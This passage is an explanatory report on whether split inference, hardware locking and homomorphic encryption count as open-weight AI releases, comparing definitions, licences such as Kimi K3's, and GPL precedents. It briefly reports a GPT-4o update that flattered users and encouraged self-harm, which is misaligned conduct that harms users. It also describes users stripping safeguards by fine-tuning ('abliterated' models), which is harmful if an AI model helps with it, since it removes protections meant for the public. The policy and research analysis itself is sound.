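# Whether split inference, hardware locking and homomorphic encryption count as open-weight releases

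## Model weights and the range of ways to release a model

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine the model's outputs, so that anyone can download and run the model. Some other ways of distributing a model come close to this definition but do not clearly meet it. For example, a developer might publish 95% of a model's weights and keep the other 5% on its own server. Users could download, copy and study the published part, but their computers would have to contact the developer's server for every word of output, because the calculation cannot finish without the missing weights.

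Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the weights and a few related numbers), according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). If Moonshot had withheld 5% of them, users would have 2.66 trillion parameters and the company would have kept the other 140 billion.

The arrangement in this example is called split inference, in which some of the model runs on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server. Two other techniques also raise the question of whether a release counts as open-weight. Hardware locking makes a model work, or work well, only on particular or approved machines. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, so a user could hold a complete model without being able to read it. How these releases are classified could affect which rules apply to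 them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes as an open question whether some open-weight models should face special requirements, such as stricter testing before release, or receive exemptions, for example from reporting rules.

### Weights, layers and inference

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which consist of many simple connected units arranged in layers. A weight is the strength of one connection. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, using many examples, until the network's outputs become useful. Inference means running the trained model on a new input to get an output, without changing the weights.

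Inference passes through the layers in order. Write h₀ for the input once the computer has turned it into numbers, and Wₖ for the weights of layer k. Each layer takes the result of the layer before it and computes

hₖ = fₖ(hₖ₋₁; Wₖ),

where fₖ consists mostly of multiplications and additions. In a language model with 80 layers of equal size, h₈₀ gives the prediction of the next word or piece of a word. A developer who publishes layers 1 to 76 and keeps layers 77 to 80 has withheld 5% of the weights. The user can compute h₇₆ at home, but h₇₆ is a long list of numbers, and getting from there to the model's answer takes the four layers on the server. Because a language model writes one piece of text at a time and repeats the calculation for each, the user needs the server again for every piece.

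Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data, to suit it to a task or change how it behaves. It alters the weights, so a person who wants to fine-tune a model needs either the weights or the cooperation of whoever has them. Many companies let customers use and fine-tune their models through an API (application programming interface), a set of rules by which one program can use another. In ordinary use, the customer's program sends a request, and the company's server runs inference and returns only the output. For fine-tuning, the customer sends training examples, and the adjusted model stays on the company's machines.

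People who have a model's weights may still be unable to use them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the hardware needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. Loading it takes 405 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits per weight and at least 810 gigabytes at the original 16 bits. The 8-bit version needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. The paper therefore separates release, meaning whether a component is available, from access, meaning whether people have the money, equipment and skill to use it.

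Few people can run that model at home, but Solaiman and colleagues still class it as open-weight. A Llama user who lacks the hardware can buy it or rent it from any of several cloud companies, whereas a user with 95% of a model is missing weights that only the developer has.

### From fully closed to fully open

There is a range of ways to release a model between open and closed, though public debate often treats release as a choice between the two. The idea of a range goes back to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), by Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Her framework, drawn from five years of announced systems, has six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through the cloud or an API, downloadable, and fully open. Systems nearer the open end are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but their risks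 are harder for the developer to control.

Staged release fits this scale a little awkwardly because it describes a schedule, whereas the other levels describe what outsiders have at a given moment. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest, and researched possible harms between releases. In 2022, Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to release the weights afterwards. Someone leaked them 12 days later. Both models ended up downloadable, and Solaiman classifies them by how they became so.

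Bengio and colleagues use a finer scale with seven levels. It leaves out staged release and separates several kinds of access that the older scale grouped together.

| Level of access | What users can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application or interface | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| API access to the model | Send requests from their own programs | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
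| API access to fine-tuning | Adapt the model to their needs on the developer's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download the weights and run the model on their own computers | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Download and run the model and its code, within the limits of the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | Download, run and modify everything without restriction | GPT-J (EleutherAI), which Solaiman lists as fully open |

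People often call the first four levels closed. The last three include downloadable weights but differ in what else the developer publishes and what the licence allows. These differences are why "open-weight" and "open source" are separate labels, although both have competing definitions.

The biggest step in the table is from the fourth row to the fifth, where all the weights move from the developer's servers to the user's disk. Before that step, the developer holds every weight, however much a customer can do with the model from outside. Bengio and colleagues present the table as a selection of options, and it has no row for split inference, which could put 95% of a model on the user's disk, for hardware locking, which gives the user a complete copy that only works on approved machines, or for homomorphic encryption, which gives the user a complete copy that stays encrypted.

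### What changes once the weights are public

A developer who publishes a model's weights loses several kinds of control at once. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) give four main reasons why published weights make risks harder to manage.

Users who run a model themselves can remove any safeguard that sits outside it. Developers commonly add filters, separate programs that check requests and answers and block harmful ones. Every request has to pass the filters when the model runs on the developer's server, but a user who runs the model at home can leave them out. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper for businesses that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once other organisations hold the weights, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls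 on enterprises* (2026).

Safeguards inside the model last longer, but users can tamper with those too. Tampering means changing the weights, for example by fine-tuning, to remove safeguards or add capabilities. Researchers have tried to train models to resist it, but Casper and colleagues estimate that the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning by other teams. Even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Bengio and colleagues report that keeping harmful material out of the training data can be ten times more effective against hostile fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", slang for a model altered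 to stop it refusing requests.

People can tamper with closed-weight models as well as open-weight ones. In several of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite, researchers removed safeguards through fine-tuning APIs. But a company running such an API can inspect the training examples, refuse a job or delete the fine-tuned model.

A developer cannot recall model weights once it has published them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A hosting site can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a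 motivated person can find a copy elsewhere. Restricting downloads to approved people does not solve the problem either because, as Solaiman points out, a recipient can send the files to others. A developer that keeps 5% of the weights on its own server can still withdraw the model by switching the server off.

The developer also cannot monitor use centrally, because requests to a model on a user's own machine never reach the developer. A company with an API can check who its customers are, look for signs of misuse and close accounts. Anthropic did this in 2026, when it found people using its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News attributes the discovery partly to Claude running on a system the company oversees.

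Casper and colleagues also list complicated supply chains and researchers' difficulty in tracking where models spread and what people do with them. Both difficulties follow largely from the four features above, because they arise when many people copy and modify a model without telling anyone.

The same features make open weights valuable. A hospital can keep patient data on its own computers, a small team can fine-tune a model for a language that large companies neglect, and a researcher can be sure of having the same version next year. The lack of filters can also help. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation, because the safeguards on leading closed models had wrongly classified the work as an attack and blocked it. More than 70 companies cited defensive uses of this kind in a July 2026 letter that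 urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubted the argument that openness makes safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

Some developers now build the distinction into their own rules. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose open-weight R1 model drew wide attention in 2025, published a risk policy in December 2026 that separates the decision to offer a model through its website and API from the decision to publish the weights. Inc. Russia reports that a model that matches the leading closed systems in a dangerous area must be shown to have a sufficient safety margin before DeepSeek publishes its weights. For models one level below that, the company is considering release in stages.

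### The two claims of Casper and colleagues

Casper and colleagues discuss the three techniques in the context of staged deployment, which means widening access to a model in steps and deciding at each step whether to go further. They start from Solaiman's range of ways to release a model and set aside steps that raise no technical problems specific to open weights, such as a beta test with a small group. That leaves split inference, hardware locking and homomorphic encryption, and a footnote makes two claims about them.

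Casper and colleagues say in a footnote that deployments using these techniques are not open-weight releases "in the traditional sense" because "users cannot independently run the full model". Running the model independently here means running all of it on one's own equipment with no further action by the developer. The user in the 95% case clearly cannot do this, because they have an incomplete model and need the developer's server. This test is stricter than the description in the paper's introduction, where open-weight models are those whose weights are publicly available to download. A complete but encrypted file might fit that description and still fail the footnote's test. The words "in the traditional sense" also leave room for a looser use of the label.

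The other claim is that the techniques can serve as intermediate steps that let a developer monitor use and assess risk before it publishes the full model. Casper and colleagues call this a "premise" of their discussion rather than a finding, and they have doubts about it. They consider it unclear whether hardware locking could help with staged release at all. They say homomorphic encryption is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 is tens of thousands of times larger than that. They expect both techniques to be useful for safety in niche applications at best. They have fewer doubts about split inference, but they note that it slows the model down and that researchers do not yet understand well how easily an attacker could recover the withheld layers.

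Either claim could be true without the other. An encrypted model that is too slow for anyone to use would not be an open-weight release, and its developer would learn almost nothing from it about how people behave once they have the unencrypted weights. Someone who calls a 95% release "open-weight" could also think it a sensible stage before publishing the last 5%. Whether a release counts as open-weight depends on what the label requires and how each technique works. It is an empirical question whether what a developer sees during partial access predicts what happens after full release, and the usefulness of partial access depends on the answer.

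So far developers have supplied little of it. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged deployment in the technical reports and model cards for 16 widely used open-weight models or model families. Ten were among the most downloaded of 2025, and the other six were image and video generators. The finding probably understates the practice somewhat, because Stable Diffusion is one of the 16 and Stability AI did begin with hosted access, although the leak cut that stage short.

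## What the definitions of an open-weight release require

Several definitions of an open-weight model are in use. The shortest, including the one in the introduction to Casper and colleagues' paper, mention only downloading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the phrase "publicly downloadable weights", and the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes weights "shared publicly for download".

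Read literally, these definitions would cover a publicly downloadable file that nobody can open. They were probably written with ordinary model files in mind. Anyone who downloads an ordinary model file can also read, run, change and copy it, so there was little reason to list those abilities separately. Split inference, hardware locking and homomorphic encryption can give people some of these abilities without the others, so it matters which ones a definition includes.

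### Where the longer definitions disagree

In the 2026 edition of the safety report, Bengio and colleagues write that once a developer has released a model's weights, "anyone can download, study, modify, share, and use them", at home or through a cloud service. They describe open release as allowing anyone to download the weights "in full", in contrast to keeping them private or giving some users limited access. They present the listed abilities as consequences of release rather than requirements for it, but theirs is the fullest of the definitions compared here.

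The July 2026 letter from technology companies contains a similar list. Its first version, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 200, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon. Both describe open-weight models as ones that "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". The list doesn't include sharing, so a developer could meet the definition by letting everyone download a model from its website but forbidding them to pass copies on. The omission may be an accident, since the signatories were arguing against restrictions on open models and didn't need an exact definition.

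The Open Source Alliance, which campaigns for open-source software, set out to write an exact definition of an open-weight model. It presented its Open Weight Definition in Paris in February 2025, hoping to stop companies from calling a model "open source" while withholding the training data. According to the group's *Open Weight Definition Aims to Prevent Open Source AI “Open Washing”* (2025), anyone must be able to download, use and distribute an open-weight model without restrictions, and nobody should need approval or have to pay a licence fee to deploy it.

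The Alliance is more lenient about study and modification, which it lets developers limit. OpenWeight's *Open Weight Definition (OWD)*, a draft on GitHub, explains that people may be unable to study or modify a model fully without its training data. But its example of limited study is observing a model's outputs for given inputs, which anyone with an API account can do with a closed model. A developer could therefore distribute a model whose weights nobody can see and argue that it meets the definition. This reading is uncertain, because the drafters were thinking about missing data rather than hidden weights, and the draft is still at version 0.1.

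The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, has a stricter standard for the label "open source AI". *The Open Source AI Definition*, in its second release candidate, says people must be free to use a system for any purpose "without having to ask for permission", to study how it works and inspect its components, to modify it for any purpose, and to share it with or without changes. To make these freedoms usable, the developer must provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The same requirements apply to a developer who publishes only weights and wants to call them open source.

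Few well-known models meet that standard. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 as the models that passed a check by volunteers. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. The Initiative's definition is therefore a poor guide to what people mean by "open-weight", but it is useful here because it spells out what openness has meant in software, including that users do not have to ask the developer for permission.

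### The six conditions

Together, these definitions give six conditions for an open-weight release: the weights must be obtainable by anyone, complete, readable, independently runnable, modifiable and redistributable. The table shows which definitions include each condition.

| Condition | Bengio and colleagues | July 2026 letter | Open Weight Definition | Open Source AI Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
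| Obtainable by anyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complete | Yes ("in full") | Implied, since users can run the model | Implied, since users can use the model | Yes, with code and data information as well |
| Readable | Yes ("study") | Yes ("inspect") | Developer may limit study, for example to observing outputs | Yes |
| Independently runnable | Yes, on users' own computers or cloud accounts | Yes, on users' own infrastructure | Implied, since deployment needs no approval | Implied, since use needs no permission |
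| Modifiable | Yes | Yes | Developer may limit modification, for example to fine-tuning | Yes |
| Redistributable | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |

Whether a release is complete depends on which model the developer says it has released. When DeepSeek published its 671-billion-parameter R1 model, it also published six smaller models, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that it had trained to imitate R1. Most people who said they were running R1 at home were using one of the smaller models, according to ifanr's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026). Each smaller model was complete, but a developer that announces an 80-layer model and publishes 76 layers has not released the model it announced. The 76 layers might still count as an open component of a model that is not open, because the Open Source Initiative applies its four freedoms to separate elements of a system as well as to the whole.

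Weights are readable if a computer can access the plain numbers, even if a person can't understand them. As 快刀青衣 (2026) points out in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, people write the source code of ordinary software and can read it line by line, whereas model weights look like enormous grids of numbers even in specialist tools. Researchers can still measure those numbers, compare them with another model's and change them, which they can't do if they see only the model's answers.

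To run a model independently, people need its weights, a description of how its layers fit together, and its inference code. The Open Source Initiative counts both the description and the code as parts of a model. People do not need the training code, which Meta leaves out of its Llama releases, yet Bengio and colleagues still class Llama 4 as open-weight.

Redistributing weights is of little use if the copy does not work for the recipient. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) sets a similar rule for legal rights in software: everyone who receives a copy of a program must get the same rights without signing a further licence. The rule is meant to stop developers from closing software indirectly, for example with a non-disclosure agreement. The equivalent for weights is that a redistributed copy should be as usable as the original.

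Some conditions depend on others. Running the full model independently requires the complete weights, and fine-tuning it at home normally requires weights the user can read. But a user can run a model without being able to read its weights, for example if it sits inside a sealed device that shows only the outputs.

Most of the conditions can also involve both legal permission to do something and the practical ability to do it. The Open Source Initiative and the Open Source Alliance write mainly about permission, because their definitions grew out of software licences. Bengio and colleagues focus more on ability, because they are concerned with what people could do with a dangerous model whether or not the licence allows it. This difference in focus accounts for much of the disagreement over real cases.

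### Kimi K3 and users without the equipment

At 4 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up

2.8 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes,

or 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes because Moonshot stores some parts of the model at 16 bits. The average is about 4.49 bits per parameter, according to Runpod, a company that rents out computing power.

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so much of it consists of specialised sub-networks called experts. It has 896 experts and uses 16 for each piece of text. Each step uses only about 104 billion parameters, which greatly reduces the amount of calculation. Memory requirements don't fall in the same way, because the next piece of text might require any of the 896 experts.

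vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a free program for running language models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X. With Nvidia's B200 chips, it takes at least 16. Eight B200s have 1,536 gigabytes of memory between them, about 24 gigabytes less than the size of the download. Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more chips, which 快刀青衣 prices at about 17 million yuan. They would draw nearly 45 kilowatts at full load, far more than an ordinary home can supply. ifanr calculates that a person would need at least 25 Mac minis with 64 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights, and the connections between them would probably be too slow for the model to be usable.

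Mint's *Are open-weight AI models like Kimi available for anyone to use?* reasonably objects that most consumers will never experience what K3 can do, because weights are useless without the computing power to run them. This is a good reason to doubt that publishing weights spreads the benefits of AI evenly, but it does little to show that K3 is not open-weight, because Moonshot has not withheld anything people need to run it. Interconnected, a blog about technology and China, notes that anyone with enough computing power can run K3 "without interacting with its maker".

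People outside Moonshot have run Kimi K3. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report on Hugging Face, describes running it on an older kind of Nvidia chip that most of the official instructions did not cover. The user's first choice of software failed because of a memory bug, so they switched to another free program. On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to companies that host models.

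One way to tell whether users lack equipment or the developer has withheld part of the model is to imagine that the developer closes down and the users have unlimited money. K3's users could keep running the model, so they lack only equipment. Users with 95% of a model would have to recover the missing layers or train substitutes, which means working around the developer's decision to withhold those layers.

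The distinction between lacking the equipment and depending on the developer is less clear when very few companies make the equipment. If a government banned exports of the necessary chips, users in some countries could not run the model, but the developer would not be withholding anything. If the developer were the only seller of a compatible chip, lacking the equipment would mean depending on the developer. K3 avoids this problem because it runs on chips from two competing manufacturers, neither of which is Moonshot. A hardware-locked model could have the problem, depending on who approves the machines.

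### Licences that bar some uses

Moonshot AI's licence for K3 lets people use, copy, modify, distribute and sell copies of the weights and code, and run and fine-tune the model, subject to two conditions. The first applies to companies that sell access to language models in a way that gives customers meaningful control over the inputs, the parameters or the training data. If such a company and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The second requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Neither condition applies to purely internal use.

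The requirement for a separate agreement is new. Willison notes that the licence for K2, the previous model, added only the display rule to a standard open-source licence. Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

Whether K3 is open-weight under this licence depends on the definition. It fits the one in the July 2026 letter, since even a large cloud company can download, inspect and modify K3 and run it on its own machines for internal purposes. It does not fit the Open Source Alliance's definition, which was written specifically for open-weight models and rules out any need for approval before deployment, including commercial deployment. That definition therefore excludes one of the most prominent open-weight models of 2026. K3 is even further from being open source, because the Open Source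 Initiative does not allow licences to exclude particular fields of use and, as Digital Trends adds, Moonshot has not released the complete training data. Moonshot seems to accept this, as Willison found that it consistently calls K3 open-weight and never open source.

Common usage follows the more lenient view. Bengio and colleagues call the conditions of Meta's Llama licences restrictive but still use Llama 4 as an example of an open-weight model. This makes sense if the label is meant to show how much control the developer has, because a licence clause does not affect how the file works. A cloud company that ignored Moonshot's terms would still have a fully working model, and Moonshot would have to find out about the breach and go to court. If Moonshot closed down, the company might have nobody to ask for permission, but the model would run as before.

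The Open Source Initiative takes no position on whether copyright covers model parameters, and expects this to become clearer as courts hear more cases. If copyright does not cover them, a developer may have a weaker claim against someone who never agreed to the licence.

Licence terms can still be strict enough to put a model outside the definitions. A ban on all modification would remove an ability that the letter and Bengio and colleagues both include. A model whose licence banned all sharing would meet only the letter's definition. K3's licence imposes neither ban, and it restricts few companies compared with the number of people who can use the model freely.

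### Downloads that need approval

In a gated release, people have to apply before they can download the weights. Casper and colleagues describe gated access as a way to give a relatively small group access to a model before it becomes fully open. Approved users may receive the whole model in a plain file, which they can then run and modify without contacting the developer again. However, a gated release does not meet the requirement that anyone can obtain the weights.

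Requiring people to enter a name and tick a box is close to a public download if everyone who does so gets the file immediately, but if staff review each application and reject some, the developer is choosing its users. The Open Source Initiative's definition for software bars licences that require even a tick-box or other explicit gesture of assent, because people also share programs through channels where there is nothing to click. It also bars discrimination against any person or group. A licence may warn users about export controls but may not include those controls in its own terms.

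If the licence lets approved users share the weights, any of them can put the file on a public site, in which case requiring approval has only delayed public access. If the licence forbids sharing, the release offers neither public availability nor permission to redistribute. Recipients may share the file anyway, as Solaiman warned, but the weights would then be public through a leak, not a release by the developer.

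Gated weights show why the two tests in Casper and colleagues' paper need to be used together. A gated release passes the test in the footnote, because an approved user can independently run the full model, but it fails the definition in the introduction, because the weights are not publicly available. An encrypted file on a public website meets the definition but fails the footnote's test. If both tests apply, neither release is open-weight.

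A gated download is still much closer to an open-weight release than split inference is. The developer has to approve the user once, before the download, and after that has no more control over that user than it would have after a public release. In split inference, the developer can withdraw the model at any time.

### Precedents in software licensing

For decades, software developers have had to decide how to treat programs published in unreadable form, devices that refuse modified software, and software that people can use only through someone else's server. These problems resemble those raised by homomorphic encryption, hardware locking and split inference, respectively, although none of the developers' answers applies exactly.

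The Open Source Definition requires developers to supply source code in the form that a programmer would prefer for making changes. It bans "deliberately obfuscated source code", which is code rewritten to be hard to understand while still working as before. It also bans substituting intermediate forms, such as the output of a program that translates the code. The Open Source Initiative explains that people cannot improve a program without modifying it, so modification has to be easy.

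Encrypted weights seem to clearly violate the same principle, and in one respect they are worse than obfuscated code. An obfuscated program runs on any suitable computer, while an encrypted model needs the key to run in the ordinary way. If the user instead computes on it with homomorphic encryption, the result is encrypted too.

The Open Source Initiative considers the preferred form for modifying an AI system to include the training code and information about the data. An ordinary open-weight release already falls short of that standard, so applying the rule in full cannot separate K3 from an encrypted model. The rule's purpose, which is to let people modify what they receive, distinguishes them better. People can fine-tune plain weights at home, as they have done with thousands of models, but they cannot do that with weights they are unable to read.

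The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007), or GPLv3, has a clause on devices that refuse modified software. The foundation's licences let anyone use and change a program on condition that they pass on the same freedom with any copies they distribute. A manufacturer could publish its device's source code, as the licence required, and design the device to reject any version the manufacturer had not approved. Users would have the right to change the program but could not run the changed version on the device they had bought.

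GPLv3 requires manufacturers of consumer products to supply "Installation Information", which includes any authorisation keys that users need to install modified versions. This information must be enough to ensure that the modified program is not "prevented or interfered with solely because modification has been made". The clause appears in a device manual reproduced in ManualsLib's *GNU General Public License (GPL3)*.

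The Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007), a sister licence with the same clause, limits the requirement to products for personal or household use, which excludes equipment made only for businesses. The requirement does not apply if nobody, including the manufacturer, can install modified software on the device, for example because the program is in permanent memory. Manufacturers may also refuse network access to a device if the modification seriously harms the network. However, the source code and the installation information must require "no special password or key for unpacking, reading or copying", and anyone who distributes the program gives up the legal power to stop users from breaking technical locks to exercise their rights under the licence.

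GPLv3's drafters clearly thought that legal permission to modify software was not enough if a device could block the modified version. That supports including practical ability in the conditions for an open-weight release. The comparison with hardware-locked models fails, however, because the owner of a locked device can still change the published source code and run it on another computer, while a hardware-locked model cannot run on another computer even unchanged. GPLv3 protects the right to modify software on one machine, and its drafters could assume that the program would run on others.

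The foundation's Affero licence addresses software that runs on servers. Under the ordinary GPL, a company has to offer source code only when it gives people copies of the program, so it could improve a free program, let people use it over a network from its own server and never publish the improvements. *Do I need to provide access to source code*, an article about the licence, explains that the Affero version is nearly identical to GPLv3 but also requires anyone who modifies the program to offer the modified source code to everyone who uses it over a network.

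Another part of the Affero licence is more relevant to split inference. It requires distributors of a program to include the source code of any subprograms that the program is "specifically designed to require", such as ones that exchange data with it closely, so they cannot hold back a piece that the rest depends on. The four withheld layers of an 80-layer model fit that description well, since the other 76 are of little use to an ordinary user without them.

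Using the Affero licence as a precedent has two problems. First, the licence creates duties for people who build on someone else's program, whereas a developer that splits its own model owns that model and owes nothing under a licence it wrote itself. At most, the precedent shows what the free-software movement thought users ought to have. Second, a person who receives the source code of a server program can usually run it on their own machine, but the same is not true of a split model. If an AI developer published all its server code, users would know exactly how the last four layers work but could not run them without their weights. To give users what the Affero licence gives them, the developer would have to publish the remaining weights, which would make the model an ordinary open-weight release.

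## Split inference: part of the model stays on the developer's server

In the 80-layer example, the cut between the user's part of the model and the developer's part comes after layer 76. A developer can put the cut anywhere in the chain of layers, and can make more than one. *What Does the Server See?* (2026), a study of how much of a user's text split inference exposes, describes a model with one cut as two functions joined end to end. For a model of n layers with the cut after layer m, and leaving the weights out of the notation, these are

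on the device: hₘ = fₘ(… f₂(f₁(h₀)))

on the server: hₙ = fₙ(… fₘ₊₁(hₘ)).

Researchers call the list of numbers hₘ an activation, and at the cut it has to travel over the network.

Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, describes a working system with two cuts. It runs Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model with 32 layers. The user's device has the first two layers and the last two, and a rented server has the 28 in between. For each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes:

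1. The device converts the latest token into numbers and runs the first two layers.
2. It sends the activation, about 8 kilobytes, to the server.
3. The server runs its 28 layers and sends back an activation of the same size.
4. The device runs the last two layers and picks the next token, which becomes the input for another round.

If the server has the last layers, as in the 80-layer example, it either picks the next token or sends back scores that the device uses to pick it. If the server has the first layers, the device sends the token and gets an activation back. The server also stores some of its layers' results from earlier tokens, so the device only has to send data for the newest token.

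### Why people split models

Some people split a model because it is too big for their own machine. Cunningham describes Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each run a few layers of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, at about one step per second. Splitting the computation this way does not make BLOOM less open, because its weights are public and anyone with enough equipment could download all of them and run the model alone.

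Split inference can also protect the user's data. Cunningham's system is for organisations such as hospitals and law firms. It keeps their readable text on site, although the activations sent to the server still reveal some of it. The privacy analysis assumes that the server lacks the weights of the user's four layers. The weights of a model like Mistral 7B are public, so the user would have to change those layers first.

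A developer can also split a model to protect its weights, the only one of the three purposes that raises a question about the open-weight label. Casper and colleagues note that most research on splitting serves the other two. Its findings about speed are still useful, because the same kind of data crosses the network whether the split protects the user's text or the developer's weights. The attacks it studies are less relevant, since most of them involve a server trying to read the user's text rather than a user trying to recover the developer's layers.

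The purpose also affects how much equipment the user needs. In *What Does the Server See?*, the device holds only a small fraction of the layers, so it does little of the computation. If a developer publishes 95% of a model, the user's hardware has to do nearly all of it. For Kimi K3, a 95% share would take up about 1.48 of the model's 1.56 terabytes, so this kind of split would not help people who lack the hardware for the full model.

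### Why every token takes a round trip

In the invented 80-layer model, let each activation have 8,192 numbers at 2 bytes each, which makes

8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes,

or about 16 kilobytes per token per crossing. That is also Cunningham's figure for a real model with 70 billion parameters. Suppose that a message takes 50 milliseconds to reach the server and return. The user then gets at most

1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 tokens per second,

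even if both machines calculate instantly. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes at least 50 seconds.

The delay is unavoidable because layer 1 cannot start on the next token until layer 80 has finished with the current one. The device is idle during each trip, and faster chips at either end do not shorten the trip. A model that sorts photographs into categories would need only one trip per photograph. Casper and colleagues point out that diffusion models, which many image generators use, have the same problem as language models because they refine a picture over many passes.

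Bandwidth matters less while the model is writing. At 20 tokens per second, the device uploads about 330 kilobytes per second, which many home connections can manage. A long prompt can take much longer to upload. The device has the whole prompt from the start and can send all its activations in one trip, but for a 100,000-token document they come to 1.6 gigabytes. Uploading that at 10 megabits per second would take about 22 minutes.

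Cunningham measured these delays over the public internet. With a round trip of about 78 milliseconds, each token took 120 milliseconds, of which the network accounted for 77, the device for 26 and the server for 16. The model produced about 8 tokens per second, compared with about 39 when the user's graphics card ran all 32 layers. Routing affected the delay more than distance did. Two companies rented out the same type of chip in Texas, but one sent all traffic through machines in Virginia, which raised the round trip to between 200 and 400 milliseconds and cut the speed to 1.2 tokens per second.

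One way to reduce the delay is to guess several tokens ahead and have the server check the guesses in a single trip. In Cunningham's tests, this produced only 1.2 to 1.3 tokens per trip on average. The 7-billion-parameter model generated programming code, which is repetitive, about 27% faster. Creative writing was no faster, because the extra guesses took time to process and were usually wrong. In the invented example, 1.25 tokens per trip would raise the limit from 20 tokens per second to 25.

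These speeds would not stop people from using a split model. Eight tokens per second is roughly as fast as a person reads, and with larger models the calculation takes longer, so the network accounts for less of the total time. The delay is a bigger problem for AI agents, which may write many thousands of tokens before anyone reads the result. Casper and colleagues consider this delay a basic disadvantage that makes split models less competitive.

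### Choosing which weights to withhold

*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) proposes withholding a small part of many layers instead of whole layers. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, and they want to cut cloud computing costs by having customers' devices do most of the calculation, without giving the customers a model they could steal.

Their method uses singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix (a grid of numbers) as a sum of simple patterns, from strongest to weakest:

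W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each σ gives the strength of a pattern, and each pair u and v describes its shape. The server keeps the first k terms and the device gets the rest. The withheld part can be very small. A grid of 8,192 by 8,192 weights has about 67 million numbers, but its ten strongest patterns take up 10 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 163,840 numbers, or 0.24% as many.

Removing those few patterns makes a model much worse at predicting text. Refael and colleagues tested LLaMA2-7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small using perplexity, a measure that is lower when a model predicts text better. For some types of matrix, removing fewer than ten patterns from a single layer raised perplexity from about 10 to several thousand. They also found that skipping whole layers near the start of a model did more harm than skipping layers near the end.

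A badly damaged model may still be easy to repair, so the group also tried to restore Phi-2 by fine-tuning the part that would be on the device. The repair failed when the device had between 92% and 97.5% of the model, and became easier when it had more. This was a single attempt on a small model by the people who designed the protection.

The device and server have to exchange intermediate results at every split layer, and the device's owner could eventually work out the withheld weights from those results. SLIP therefore hides them. Write a for the activation and D for the device's part of the matrix. The server adds a list of random numbers r and sends a + r. The device multiplies this by D and returns the answer, from which the server subtracts Dr:

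D(a + r) − Dr = Da.

The server has the result it needs, and the device has seen only numbers that look random.

Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025), in *SLIP-SEC*, turn this into formal definitions and proofs. They begin with what counts as a successful copy. If a model's risk is its average error on a task, then a copy is an ε-approximation of the original when

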